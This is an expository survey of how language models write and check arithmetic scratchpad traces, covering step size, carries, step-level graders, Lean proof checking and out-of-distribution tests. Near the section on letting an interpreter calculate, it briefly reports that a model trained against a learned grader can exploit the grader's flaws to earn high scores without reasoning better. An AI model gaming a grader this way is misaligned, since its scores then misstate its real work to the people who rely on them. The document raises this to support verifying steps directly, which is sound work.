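A longer trace helps if it breaks the calculation into steps that are easier for the model than the original problem. Lee and colleagues showed this with two detailed formats for subtraction. For a problem with a negative answer, such as 128 − 367, one format followed the school method of comparing the numbers, swapping them, and putting a minus sign in front of the result. The other subtracted column by column without swapping, which gives 1 in the units, 6 in the tens after borrowing, and −3 in the hundreds, and then combined these as −300 + 61 = −239.

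The unfamiliar method worked considerably better. Most errors with the school method came from the comparison at the start, where the model had to determine in one step which number was larger. The column subtractions that followed were usually correct. A designer who copies the school method can therefore include a step that is easy for children but hard for the network.

Scratchpads for sines and square roots were less useful for the same reason. The square-root format used Newton's method, which improves a guess by repeated division, and each division is about as hard as the original problem. With 1,000 examples, GPT-3 got the square root exactly right to four decimals 4.6% of the time with the trace and 0.7% without it. For sines, the trace made almost no difference: accuracy was 10.3% with it and 11.0% without it.

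An oversized step can spoil an otherwise correct trace. Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, gives an example from a model with about 10.6 million parameters outside its embeddings. To multiply 983 by 43, the model split the numbers into hundreds, tens and units and correctly wrote all six partial products: 36,000, 2,700, 3,200, 240, 120 and 9. The format then required it to add all six at once, and it wrote 43,992 instead of 42,269. The same model added two numbers of up to three digits with over 90% accuracy. Kasliwal suggests adding the partial products one at a time, but did not test this.

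Kasliwal changed the format for division. In the original traces, the model guessed large parts of the quotient, and in the new ones it found one digit at a time. For 3024 ÷ 6, it divides 30 by 6 to get 5, brings down the 2, which is too small to divide by 6 and gives 0, then brings down the 4 to make 24 and gets 4. The quotient is 504. Accuracy on 25 test problems rose from 4% to 56%. On a larger test, the new model solved 87% of problems with a one-digit divisor and 9% of those with a two-digit divisor, where each digit of the quotient is harder to find. Kasliwal trained each model once and also changed the order of the training material, so the new format may not account for all of the improvement.

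Steps can also be too small. In *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022) had to fit each trace into the limited context of Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. When two long numbers are multiplied one pair of digits at a time, the number of steps grows with the square of the number of digits. Codex could already multiply a one-digit number by a three-digit number fairly reliably, so they made that the basic step. This shortened the traces, and accuracy on products of seven digits reached 79.7%, compared with 5.5% for an ordinary chain of thought.

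### Carries, remaining digits and the rule behind them

A model can work out what a format's symbols mean by learning from thousands of examples, but it has much less information when it sees only three in a prompt. Codex performed extremely poorly when Zhou and colleagues prompted it with the 2021 scratchpad format, and they attributed this to ambiguity. In 182 + 376, for example, the units column produces no carry and the tens column produces one. A reader who already knows addition sees why, but the example is equally consistent with a rule that the tens column always carries.

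Their alternative, *algorithmic prompting*, spells out the rule at every step. For 8 + 7, the trace shows that the sum is 15, that 15 is more than 10, that the answer digit is the remainder 5, and that the carry is (15 − 5)/10 = 1. It also restates the remaining digits. Given three such examples, with answers of at most five digits, Codex correctly solved 90.5% of additions with 19-digit answers, compared with 9.5% when the three examples showed only problems and answers.

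Zhou and colleagues then found that accuracy fell when they left out the calculation of the carry, even though the trace still stated the carry's value. It also fell when they stopped restating the remaining digits. Restating them let the model always take the last digit in the list, rather than find the next digit by its changing position in the original number. *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023) describes a similar "recursive scratchpad", which restates the remaining digits in reverse order before each column to help with longer sums.

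Restating the digits creates its own errors. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, Codex never made a mistake when adding the two digits and the carry in a column. But in 54% of the additions it got wrong, it had miscopied the remaining digits of the second number. Most errors came early in the trace, when there were the most digits left to copy. Someone checking such a trace should therefore check the copied digits against the previous line as carefully as they check the sums.

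Even the names in the format affected accuracy. Accuracy fell slightly when Zhou and colleagues removed most of the ordinary language and kept only symbols and keywords such as "Len" for the length of a list. It fell further when they replaced the keywords with meaningless strings, and it fell sharply when they used misleading ones, such as "Min" for a maximum. Codex was interpreting the format using its earlier training, so a label that would confuse a human reader can also lead the model to make errors.

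Lee and colleagues also tested whether the written values had to be correct. They trained small models on terse scratchpads with random carries, random answer digits or both, but kept the final answers correct. The models needed more examples but eventually added perfectly, so they had learned to get the answer without the values in the trace. Codex's accuracy, however, dropped almost to zero when every step in the prompt contained an error, such as 8 + 6 + 0 = 15 where the 6 should have been a 7. Codex probably did worse because it had only three correct answers from which to learn a way around the faulty steps, while the small models had thousands.

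### Fitting the format into longer work

The 2021 scratchpads had to fit into 512 tokens. Codex could handle 8,000, but Zhou and colleagues still stopped at 19-digit answers because the algorithmic traces for longer ones began to exceed that limit. Later models accept far longer texts, but writing out every digit still takes many tokens.

Writing out arithmetic in detail can also interfere with other reasoning. When Zhou and colleagues inserted the addition algorithm into worked solutions of school word problems, Codex became much worse at working out what to add. They had more success when one copy of the model reasoned about the problem and passed each sum to a second copy, whose prompt contained only the addition algorithm. On 50 word problems with large numbers, this raised the share of correct additions from 61.9% to 98.4% and overall accuracy from 27.4% to 55.8%. However, the first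 copy set up the problem correctly in only 57.7% of cases, down from 70.6%, because it had to mark the sums with special symbols.

Details of layout that seem cosmetic deserve as much care as the steps. In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) trained very small models to answer every possible sum of two numbers below 100, written as `49+07=056`, and they reached 92% accuracy. When Shintani added an extra zero in front of each number, as in `049+007=0056`, accuracy fell to 0.08%. Training on both layouts raised accuracy on the longer one to 44% but lowered it on the original to 59%. These models answered without writing out steps, and a scratchpad adds many more such details, including spaces, brackets and the separators between digits. Zhou and colleagues found that Codex handled digits better when they were separated by commas than by spaces. A designer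 has to settle these details before training, and a tester who accidentally changes one may mistake a layout problem for a failure of arithmetic.

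## Checking a trace step by step

A short program can check an arithmetic trace as follows:

1. Parse each line into the values it uses, the operation, and the result it states.
2. Redo the operation on those values and compare the results.
3. Confirm that each value comes from the problem or matches the result of an earlier line.
4. Confirm that the final answer is the result of the last line.
5. Report the first line that fails.

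For 347 × 28, the program recomputes 347 × 8 = 2776, 347 × 20 = 6940 and 2776 + 6940 = 9716. It must also confirm that the multipliers, 8 and 20, add up to 28. Otherwise it would accept a trace that split 28 into 8 and 30, because 347 × 8 = 2776, 347 × 30 = 10410 and 2776 + 10410 = 13186 are all true. Step 4 covers a model that works out 9716 and then answers 9761.

Matching values against earlier lines catches copying errors, which appeared in more than half of the additions that Codex got wrong in Zhou and colleagues' tests. It can miss a step that uses the wrong quantity, because two quantities can have the same value, as some did in Puduppully and colleagues' word problems. If the format gives each quantity a name, the program can compare names as well as values.

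The parser will not be able to read some lines. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes a small arithmetic checker in a larger system for grading mathematical proofs. The checker accepts only numbers, arithmetic operations and comparisons, and it uses exact fractions where it can. It passes 3 + 4 = 7, refutes 1² + 2² = 7, and returns "inconclusive" for any claim that contains a variable or an ellipsis. Inconclusive lines need a separate count. If a program can read only 40 of a trace's 50 lines and all 40 pass, the other 10 are still unchecked.

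### Two wrong traces for one product

| Line | Correct trace | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 347 × 8 | 2776 | 2776 | 2786 |
| 347 × 20 | 6940 | 6840 | 6930 |
| Sum of the two products | 9716 | 9616 | 9716 |

Trace A has one mistake, 6840, which should be 6940. The last line correctly adds 2776 + 6840 to get 9616, but the earlier mistake makes this answer 100 too low. In trace B, the first product is 10 too high and the second is 10 too low, so the errors cancel and the answer is right. Someone who checks only the answers would reject trace A and accept trace B, even though trace B has more mistakes.

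Nwadike and colleagues propose two scores for the steps. The step validity rate is the share of valid steps in each trace, averaged over all traces. The verified solution rate is the share of traces in which every step is valid. Together, traces A and B have an answer accuracy of 50%, a step validity rate of 50% and a verified solution rate of zero. The two 50% figures match by coincidence, since trace A has a higher share of valid steps than trace B but reaches the wrong answer.

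Errors rarely cancel exactly, but bad reasoning can lead to a right answer in other ways. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured how often this happened on school word problems. Their trace error rate is the share of correctly answered problems in which human annotators found at least one wrong step. They were particularly interested in these cases because wrong steps behind a right answer are much harder to filter out than wrong answers, which anyone can catch with an answer key.

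Two versions of a 70-billion-parameter model gave wrong answers about equally often but differed in their trace error rates. The version trained only on whether its final answers were right gave wrong answers 23.5% of the time and had a trace error rate of 19.8%. The version trained to imitate human solutions gave wrong answers 22.3% of the time and had a trace error rate of 11.4%. The trace error rates are rough because annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both annotators marked it, and 31.7% if one annotator was enough.

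More recent models also reach right answers by wrong steps. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested four leading models on 32 questions. GPT-5 reached 4 of its 29 right answers by faulty reasoning, and o4-mini reached 12 of its 25 that way, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet in between. A weaker model had only ever reached the right answers to these questions by faulty reasoning, so the rates on ordinary questions are probably lower.

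In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) tested seven models on four benchmarks and found no significant correlation between the coherence of traces and the accuracy of answers. However, they measured coherence with a classifier that looks for contradictions between neighbouring sentences. Nothing in trace B contradicts the line before it, so a classifier of this kind could rate it as fully coherent. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether traces whose steps hold up when recomputed tend to have correct answers.

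### Which lines count as wrong

The last line of trace A is correct by the usual definition of a valid step, because it follows from the lines above it. Examiners who give credit for such a step call this "error carried forward". *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule. Its experts labelled 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems, and marked a step as wrong if it contained a mistake or was derived from one. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) argues that the correctness of a single step is no longer well defined once an earlier step has failed, so it labels the whole trace up to each point.

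Trace A has one wrong line if the grader carries errors forward and two if not. Step accuracies from benchmarks with different rules are therefore not comparable. The position of the first error is worth reporting because it is the same under either rule and shows a reader where to start. For proofs, *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) distinguishes the first fatal error from local defects that need not invalidate the whole argument. This distinction rarely applies to a sum, because a wrong digit nearly always changes the result unless another error cancels it.

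### How errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. A 50-step trace is entirely correct about 61% of the time at 99% accuracy per step, and about 95% of the time at 99.9%. The first error falls on step k with probability pᵏ⁻¹(1 − p), which *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) identifies as a geometric distribution. At 99% accuracy, the first error comes at step 100 on average.

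Even if the steps are not independent, the probability of a fully correct trace is a product of n factors, each the probability that a step is right given that all the earlier ones were. The formula pⁿ applies only if every factor equals p, and the factors might differ, for example because some steps are harder than others. Codex made most of its copying errors early, when it had the most digits to copy, whereas the olympiad solutions that Pandit and colleagues collected tended to go wrong only after a few steps.

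Errors can also cluster in certain problems. A model that has learned one multiplication fact wrongly, for example, will fail on every problem that needs it and may do well on the rest. Suppose a model never errs on half of its problems and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average accuracy is 99% per step, but it completes 50 steps without error 68% of the time, rather than the 61% that pⁿ predicts. Here pⁿ underestimates the reliability of long traces. It overestimates their reliability if someone measures p on short traces and the later steps of long ones are harder.

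The grading rule also affects whether pⁿ applies. In Pandit and colleagues' data, 58% of steps were correct and a solution had about nine steps, so pⁿ would predict a fully correct solution less than 1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of their three models, got 4 out of 72 solutions fully correct, or 5.6%. Under this rule, one mistake can cause all the later steps to be marked wrong, so errors come in runs, and step accuracy measured this way should not be used in the formula.

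Reasoning models also go back and correct themselves. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that models checked individual steps about 19 times per trace and the whole answer about 6 times. The corrected statements were more likely than the originals to be right and to contribute to the correct final answer. Earlier studies of whole-answer checks had found that most of these checks only restated the answer, whether it was right or wrong.

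Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p and fixes a share c of its errors before it uses the wrong values. The chance that a given step leaves an uncorrected error then falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − c). With p at 99% and c at 80%, the chance of completing 50 steps with no uncorrected error rises from 61% to 90%. This assumes that the model leaves its correct values alone. If it also replaced 1% of them with wrong ones, the chance would be 55%, lower than the 61% without self-correction.

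A checker needs a rule for errors that the model later corrects. Suppose a model writes 347 × 20 = 6840, then "wait, that should be 6940", and uses 6940 in the sum. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) instructs its labelling model to mark a step as incorrect if a later step had to correct a flaw in it. That rule is reasonable for training a model to write better steps. For checking whether the answer is correct, it makes more sense to compare later lines with the corrected value and count corrected and uncorrected errors separately.

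### Graders for steps in ordinary language

A program can recompute 347 × 28, but it can't parse "since each crate holds the same number, we multiply". Researchers train or prompt a language model to grade steps like this. A *process reward model* is a model trained to score each step of a solution. *Process supervision* means giving feedback on each step, to either the grader or the model that writes the solutions. *Outcome supervision* means giving feedback only on the final answer.

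Uesato and colleagues trained a grader on 1,560 solutions in which annotators had marked the first major mistake. Their model then wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the grader chose one. Compared with taking the most common answer, this cut the trace error rate from 11.4% to 3.5% and wrong answers from 22.3% to 14.1%. A grader trained only on final answers did almost as well, at 4.4% and 14.8%. This second grader's scores matched the annotators' labels for steps more closely than the answer labels it was trained on. The researchers were surprised by this and warned that it might be specific to their dataset.

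Step labels made more of a difference on harder problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) collected 800,000 labels for steps in solutions to competition-style problems. To make better use of the annotators' time, they mostly selected solutions that reached a wrong answer but that the current grader had rated highly. Annotators labelled each solution only up to its first mistake. The grader scores a solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step is correct, which is the compounding formula with a separate p for every step.

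Choosing from up to 1,860 solutions per problem, the process-supervised grader picked one with the right answer 78.2% of the time. An outcome-supervised grader reached 72.4%, and picking the most common answer reached 69.6%. The two graders had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller graders trained on the same solutions, and process supervision again did better. All of these scores depend on final answers, so choosing trace B would have counted as a success.

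Later benchmarks test graders on the steps directly. ProcessBench, which *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes, contains solutions to school and competition problems with the first error marked. Its main score is the harmonic mean of a grader's accuracy on faulty solutions and on error-free ones, so a grader that approves everything scores zero. One specialised grader, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on the olympiad solutions of Pandit and colleagues. The weaker graders in that study mostly failed by marking nearly every step as correct, which is worse than rejecting correct steps if a person relies on the grader to find errors.

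*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models on 200 proofs in October 2026. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) tested several models on 100 artificial traces of seven to ten steps. The table shows the best result for a prompted model in these and three other tests.

| Test | What the grader had to do | Best model | Success |
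|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-level solutions, Pandit and colleagues | Find the first error, or report none | GPT-5 | 70.6%* |
| Olympiad-style proofs, Wang and colleagues | The same | GPT-5.4 | 72.3% |
| University-level proofs, Wang and colleagues | The same | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% |
| Artificial traces, *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* | Find the first unsupported step | Gemini 3.1 | 82.5% |
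| Proofs, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | Label every step correctly | Claude Opus 5 | 80.3% |

*Average of the accuracies on faulty and on error-free solutions.

On the artificial traces, Gemini 3.1 classified 94.1% of individual steps correctly, so a grader that is right about most steps can still miss the first error fairly often. The proofs are much harder than arithmetic, and graders should do better on a school word problem. Some of the reference labels in Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' test are also doubtful. They came from an automatic process, and all four commercial models disagreed with them on the same 26 proofs. When another model audited a sample of steps that this process had marked as mathematical errors, it judged 43% of them sound.

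Pandit and colleagues found that letting a grader reason for longer improved its accuracy considerably, while taking a majority vote over several quick judgements did not. Strong models also located the first error more accurately when they had to give a verdict on every step, though some weaker models got worse. Wang and colleagues broke proofs into smaller steps and added formal checks, which raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the olympiad-style proofs from 72.3% to 81.4%.

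A program that recomputes 347 × 20 establishes whether the step is correct, while even a good learned grader only predicts it. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) draws this distinction and argues that a learned grader can be gamed. According to *VeriGate* (2026), a model that trains against such a grader can learn to exploit its flaws and earn high scores without reasoning any better. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) warns that even without such training, false proofs in formal-sounding language can easily deceive models on unfamiliar mathematics. It therefore makes sense to recompute every line that a program can parse and leave only the rest to a grader.

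### Letting an interpreter do the calculation

A model can also write its trace as a program and have an interpreter do the calculation. Nwadike and colleagues cite two methods from 2022 that do this, program-aided language models (PAL) and program-of-thoughts prompting, and note that anyone can check such a trace by running it. For 347 × 28, the model writes `347 * 28` and the interpreter returns 9716. The interpreter does not make the small errors that accumulate over a long written calculation, so p is effectively 1 for those steps.

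Chain of Code, a method from 2023, extends this to steps that no interpreter can run. A model might write a line that calls a function to decide whether a review is sarcastic, although no such function exists. The interpreter runs the lines it can, and the model supplies the results of the others. Those results are ordinary model output, so rerunning the program does not check them.

The interpreter also doesn't check whether the program fits the problem. Suppose 28 crates of 347 bolts arrive at a warehouse, 3 crates go back, and the question is how many bolts remain. The program `347 * 28` runs without error and prints 9716, but the correct answer is 347 × 25 = 8675. Such errors can make up most of the remaining mistakes once the arithmetic is reliable, as they did when Zhou and colleagues passed each sum to a second copy of Codex. Uesato and colleagues' models could use a calculator, so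 many of the wrong steps annotators found in their traces were probably also mistakes about what to calculate.

### Proof checkers and the problem of translation

Some steps make general claims, such as that an integer is even whenever its square is even. Running a program on examples can't establish such a claim, but a proof assistant such as Lean can check a proof of it. A person or, more often, a model writes the claim and its proof in Lean's formal language, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows by its rules.

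Lean checks only the statement it receives. If that statement is 347 × 28 = 9716, Lean will confirm it and miss both errors in trace B. To find them, the checker has to submit 347 × 8 = 2786 and 347 × 20 = 6930 as separate statements. Wang and colleagues make the same point about proofs. If a proof goes from a to b and then from b to c, a formal proof that a implies c doesn't show that either step is sound.

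The formal statement also has to mean the same as the original step. In Wang and colleagues' system, a language model compares the two before Lean's result can count. Human experts judged 20 of 135 formal statements unfaithful, and the model had accepted 13 of those 20. Some had extra assumptions that made the claim easier to prove, some stated less than the original, and some were trivially true. When Wang and colleagues loosened this comparison, accuracy with GPT-5.4 fell from 81.4% to 70.9%, slightly below its accuracy with no formal help.

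*Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes the same difficulty with a theorem prover that works on steps translated into first-order logic. A translation can be well formed and still have the wrong meaning. If the prover's result for the conclusion then differs from the reference answer, the system can't determine whether the translation or the reference is wrong, so it translates again.

Breaking a proof into smaller steps carries a similar risk, because the model that rewrites it may repair or move a mistake without flagging the change. Wang and colleagues audited 50 proofs and found that the rewriting had preserved the first error, or the absence of any error, in 43 of them.

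A failure in Lean is also weak evidence that the original step is wrong. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had a model write each step of a proof in both ordinary language and Lean, then used Lean's results to label the ordinary-language steps. Many formal steps failed for technical reasons, such as applying a rewriting rule in the wrong direction. An auditing model judged 77% to 93% of these steps mathematically sound, depending on the category. The researchers therefore dropped proofs whose first failure was technical.

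The remaining 10,634 proofs, with 152,005 steps labelled without human annotation, still made good training data. After training on them, a grader with 4 billion parameters labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of the test proofs, up from 48.2%, compared with 60.3% after training on Lightman and colleagues' human labels. On ProcessBench, however, the grader trained on the human labels scored higher, at 83.0 against 74.9.

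### What a passed check licenses

When every line of a trace passes and the last result is the answer, the answer follows from the steps. For 347 × 28, the program can read the problem directly, so the check establishes that the product is 9716. For the warehouse problem, a passing check means the answer is right if the steps describe the crates correctly, which a person or a grader has to judge separately.

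Neither conclusion depends on how the model produced the text. The program would return the same verdict if a pupil had written the lines.

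## Testing traces on longer and unfamiliar problems

A model that writes valid traces for five-digit sums may have learned how to add, or only how to add five-digit numbers. Testing it on more five-digit sums won't show which, but an out-of-distribution (OOD) test can if the tester changes one property of the problems at a time and scores the trace separately from the answer.

### Building the test

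Testers often hold back a random fifth of the data and test the model on it. Shintani shows that a lookup table can pass this test, using the 10,000 possible sums of two numbers below 100. Each column consists of two digits and an incoming carry, so only 200 different columns exist, and a random 80% of the sums contains all of them. A table built from those columns answered every held-back sum correctly. When every held-back sum contained a pair of units digits missing from the training set, such a table answered none.

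A harder test uses problems with one property outside the training range. The examples below assume a model trained on short problems in a single layout.

| Property changed | Example of a change | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | From five-digit to nine-digit numbers | Two numbers to add, same layout |
| Steps | From adding two numbers to adding five | Digits per number |
| Nesting depth | From (7 − 2) × 3 + 4 × 6 to ((7 − 2) × 3 + 4) × 6 | The numbers and operations |
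| Combination | Adding and then multiplying, after training on each alone | The size of the numbers |
| Format | From 49+07 to 049+007 | The quantities |

Some properties of a problem tend to change together, and a careless test will confuse them. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) studied parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Longer strings usually contain more ones, so the researchers fixed the length at 30 bits and trained models on strings with 10 to 20 ones. The models, which answered directly, were perfect in that range and no better than guessing outside it, even though the length had not changed. With short computer programs, the longest chain of dependent operations predicted difficulty better than the number of lines did. A tester who lengthens sums should therefore also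 record how many carries they contain and how far each carry travels.

Each OOD set needs a companion set of fresh problems from the training range, with the same layout and output limit. If the model also fails on the companion set, its failure on the OOD set can't be attributed to poor generalization. Success within the training range doesn't reliably predict success on longer problems. Anil and colleagues trained the same model on the same data with different learning rates and batch sizes, and the resulting models did about equally well within the training range but very differently on longer strings. A single training run is therefore weak evidence about generalization.

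Scoring the trace and the answer separately gives four possible outcomes, including a right answer after a wrong trace and a wrong answer after a trace that was correct until the last step. Outputs that stop before reaching an answer need their own count.

### Worked examples in training and in the prompt

The 2021 scratchpads carried over to nine- and ten-digit sums to some extent. Anil and colleagues, who call that result modest, tested length generalisation more systematically with versions of LaMDA, a Google language model. In a parity task, the model had to determine whether a string of bits contained an odd number of 1s (parity 1) or an even number (parity 0). For the bits 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1, the scratchpad kept a running parity, 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0, whose last digit is the answer. Each step needs only the previous parity and the next bit, so a model that had learned the step could in principle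 handle a string of any length.

Fine-tuned scratchpad models were close to perfect at the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy fell on longer strings, much as it did for models that answered directly. Among the direct-answer models, one with 64 billion parameters generalized no better than one with 244 million. Longer inputs caused the scratchpad models to make mistakes throughout the trace, including in the first few steps, which they could do correctly in a short problem.

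Anil and colleagues got a different result with prompting. They rephrased parity as a story about people who do or don't flip a coin, and put a few worked examples with about four people in the prompt. Without further training, a LaMDA model with 128 billion parameters could then follow the pattern for up to 20 people with fair accuracy. Zhou and colleagues' addition prompts for Codex also worked on longer sums.

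When the researchers fine-tuned the model on prompts that included worked examples, its error rate per step stayed roughly constant as the trace grew. In that case pⁿ is a fair estimate of the share of long traces that are fully correct. For the models fine-tuned without examples in the prompt, the error rate rose abruptly on long inputs, so an estimate of their accuracy there based on short problems would have been far too high.

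The advantage of prompting depended on the task. On programs that assign true or false to a series of variables, the model was weak before any fine-tuning, and adding worked examples to the fine-tuning made little difference. Where the examples did help, they seem to have helped the model extend a skill it already had.

### Multiplication beyond the training sizes

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on scratchpad traces of long multiplication. Each trace showed the multiplication one pair of digits at a time, with the carries, followed by the partial products and their sum. The training problems went up to three digits by two. GPT-3 was almost perfect on new problems of those sizes but failed on larger ones. The result was the same when they trained it to answer directly, using about 1.8 million products of up to four digits by two.

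Small networks sometimes begin to generalize long after they have fitted their training data, so Dziri and colleagues kept training. They made 40 passes over the scratchpad data for $40,000 and 60 passes over the direct answers for $50,000. Neither run helped with larger products.

They also classified the errors in each trace by comparing it with a correct calculation. Suppose a model working on 347 × 28 writes 347 × 20 = 6840 instead of 6940. This is a local error because the step is wrong even though its inputs are right. If the model then correctly adds 2776 and 6840 to get 9616, the wrong sum is a propagation error. If it writes 9716 instead, it has made a restoration error, because the value is right but doesn't follow from the lines above. In traces from fine-tuned GPT-3 and from GPT-4 prompted with worked examples, propagation errors were usually more common than local ones. The models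 could do most single steps but completed few long calculations without an error.

When GPT-3 multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, which its scratchpad training had not included, 82.3% of its correct answers had at least one error in the trace. Dziri and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 had memorized many products from its original training text, which would have contained far fewer worked steps. They had no access to the model's activations and could not confirm this.

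Partial credit for correct digits would have hidden some of the failure, because a model can get the first and last digits right while skipping the difficult middle of the calculation. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can get the 6 in 9716 from 7 × 8 alone. The first digit depends largely on the first digits of the two numbers. The models learned both shortcuts, with and without scratchpads.

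*Faith and Fate* also proves that if errors are independent and rarely cancel, they compound until a wrong answer is almost certain. The proof holds for any fixed error rate above zero, so it doesn't predict whether a particular model will begin to fail at four digits or four thousand.

### Unseen combinations of familiar steps

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on an artificial task so that they would know exactly which problems were unfamiliar to a model. The task uses short strings of letters and two operations. One operation replaces every letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in turn, and the trace records the string produced by the first.

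Tested on the combinations they had trained on, the models were perfect. On new combinations, almost none of their outputs had both the right trace and the right answer, but the two parts failed in different ways:

| Trained on | Tested on | Trace correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other three combinations | Move, then move | 100% | 0.01% |
| The other three combinations | Replace, then replace | 100% | 0.01% |
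| Replace, then move | Move, then replace | 0% | 100% |
| Move, then replace | Replace, then move | 0% | 100% |

A model asked to move the letters twice would correctly write PPLEA, then carry out an operation from a combination it knew, such as replacing the letters. In the lower rows, the two operations give CCYRN in either order, so a model that always uses the order it learned gets the right answer through the wrong intermediate string. Someone who scored only the answers would conclude that these models had generalized perfectly.

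The models also failed when the length changed slightly. After training on four-letter strings, they could not handle strings of three or five letters. Those trained only on one-step problems failed on two-step ones. Inserting, deleting or changing a token in the question also lowered accuracy, especially when the change affected the string or the names of the operations. Such a change can alter the problem itself, however, so a test of format should use only changes that leave the right answer the same.

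Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with a theorem that limits how much worse a model can do on test problems than on training problems. The limit includes the term 2BΔ, where B is the largest possible loss on a problem and Δ measures how far the two distributions differ, from 0 to 1. If a model is trained on problems with up to eight digits and tested on problems with nine or more, the distributions don't overlap and Δ is 1. The theorem's upper limit on the test loss is then larger than 2B. No loss can exceed B anyway, so the theorem allows for failure on unfamiliar problems but gives no reason to expect it.

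Small models trained on two operations may not represent large models trained on much of the internet. Training on only two operations is unlikely to teach a model that operations in general can be combined freely. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in models from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and similar trends after fine-tuning two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the task, so size alone probably doesn't explain it. But fine-tuning a large model on a narrow task can teach it narrow habits, as Anil and colleagues' results suggest, and doesn't show what the same model would do if the operations were explained in a prompt. The models also learned the missing combination quickly after further training in which it made up about 0.015% of the data.

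### One low score, several failures

A single score on longer problems can combine several different failures. Shintani separated them for very small models that had trained on all two-digit sums, by using test sets that each add one difficulty:

| Example | New difficulty |
|---|---|
| `49+07=056` | None |
| `049+007=0056` | A wider layout |
| `241+320=0561` | Hundreds digits to add |
| `289+173=0462` | A carry into the hundreds |
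| `782+289=1071` | A carry into the thousands |

These models answered without a trace, but the method applies equally to traces. Their accuracy first collapsed on the wider layout. Models that had also trained on that layout still got less than 1% of true three-digit sums right, because they treated the hundreds place as a sign that a carry had occurred. In a two-digit sum, the hundreds place can only be 0 or 1, and it shows only whether there was a carry.

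Extra training examples aimed at this mistake raised the share of answers with the correct top two digits to between 31% and 69%, depending on the test set. Repeating the same amount of ordinary data had almost no effect. But at most 4.5% of answers were entirely correct, because the models attached wrong lower digits to correct upper ones. Examples that taught the lower digits together with the correct upper ones raised the share of entirely correct answers to between 54% and 70%. In a slightly larger model, 95% to 97% of the remaining wrong answers with correct top digits were wrong only in the tens digit. That digit tended to be too low when the tens column produced no carry and too high when it did.

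If Shintani had reported only the share of correct three-digit sums, fixing the hundreds place would have looked like a failure. Scoring each digit, or each line of a trace, shows which obstacle a change in training has removed.

### When a longer trace makes things worse

Direct answers sometimes generalize better than traces. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) fine-tuned models to judge whether statements in propositional logic are true. Some models answered directly, and others first wrote a proof in Lean. All were trained on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested on statements with longer proofs.

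The researchers compared types of problems by breadth (the number of distinct statements of a given size) and depth (the number of proof steps). The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder on the pigeonhole problems and the 32-billion-parameter version on the others. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on true statements and on false ones. For traces, the table gives a range because the records of unfinished outputs don't show which statements were true.

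| Problems | Shape | Direct answer | With trace | Direct, balanced | Trace, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any logical connectives | Broad, shallow | 78.6% | 88.3% | 79.7% | 87.9–88.9% |
| Only "if … then" | Broad, shallow | 34.8% | 76.4% | 59.1% | 66.6–69.6% |
| Is an item in a list? | Narrow | 100% | 96.6% | 100% | 96.2–97.1% |
| Pigeonhole problems | Narrow, deep | 83.4% | 36.6% | 90.5% | 33.8–59.4% |

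The balanced figures are needed because the share of true statements changed along with proof length. Among the "if … then" statements, 99% were true in training but only 14.3% in the test. A program that always answered "false" would have scored 85.7% on the test, more than either model. Balancing reduces the advantage of traces on these problems from about 42 points to between 7 and 11. Traces still preserved accuracy on broad problems where direct answers lost it, and direct answers still did much better on the deep pigeonhole problems.

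The advantage on broad problems came from writing the proof at the time of answering. Tong and colleagues took a model already trained on proofs and continued training one version to write proofs and another to answer directly. With any connectives allowed, the version that wrote proofs reached a median of 82%, compared with 69% for the other. Nye and colleagues had found the same for addition in 2021.

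In a second task, a one-layer transformer had to decide whether two symbols belonged to the same chain, after training only on symbols that were close together. As the number of chains grew, the accuracy of direct answers on distant symbols fell roughly with the square of that number, while accuracy with traces stayed level. Longer chains favored direct answers. Doubling the network's width let it handle chains twice as long when it answered directly, but only about 1.4 times as long when it wrote traces.

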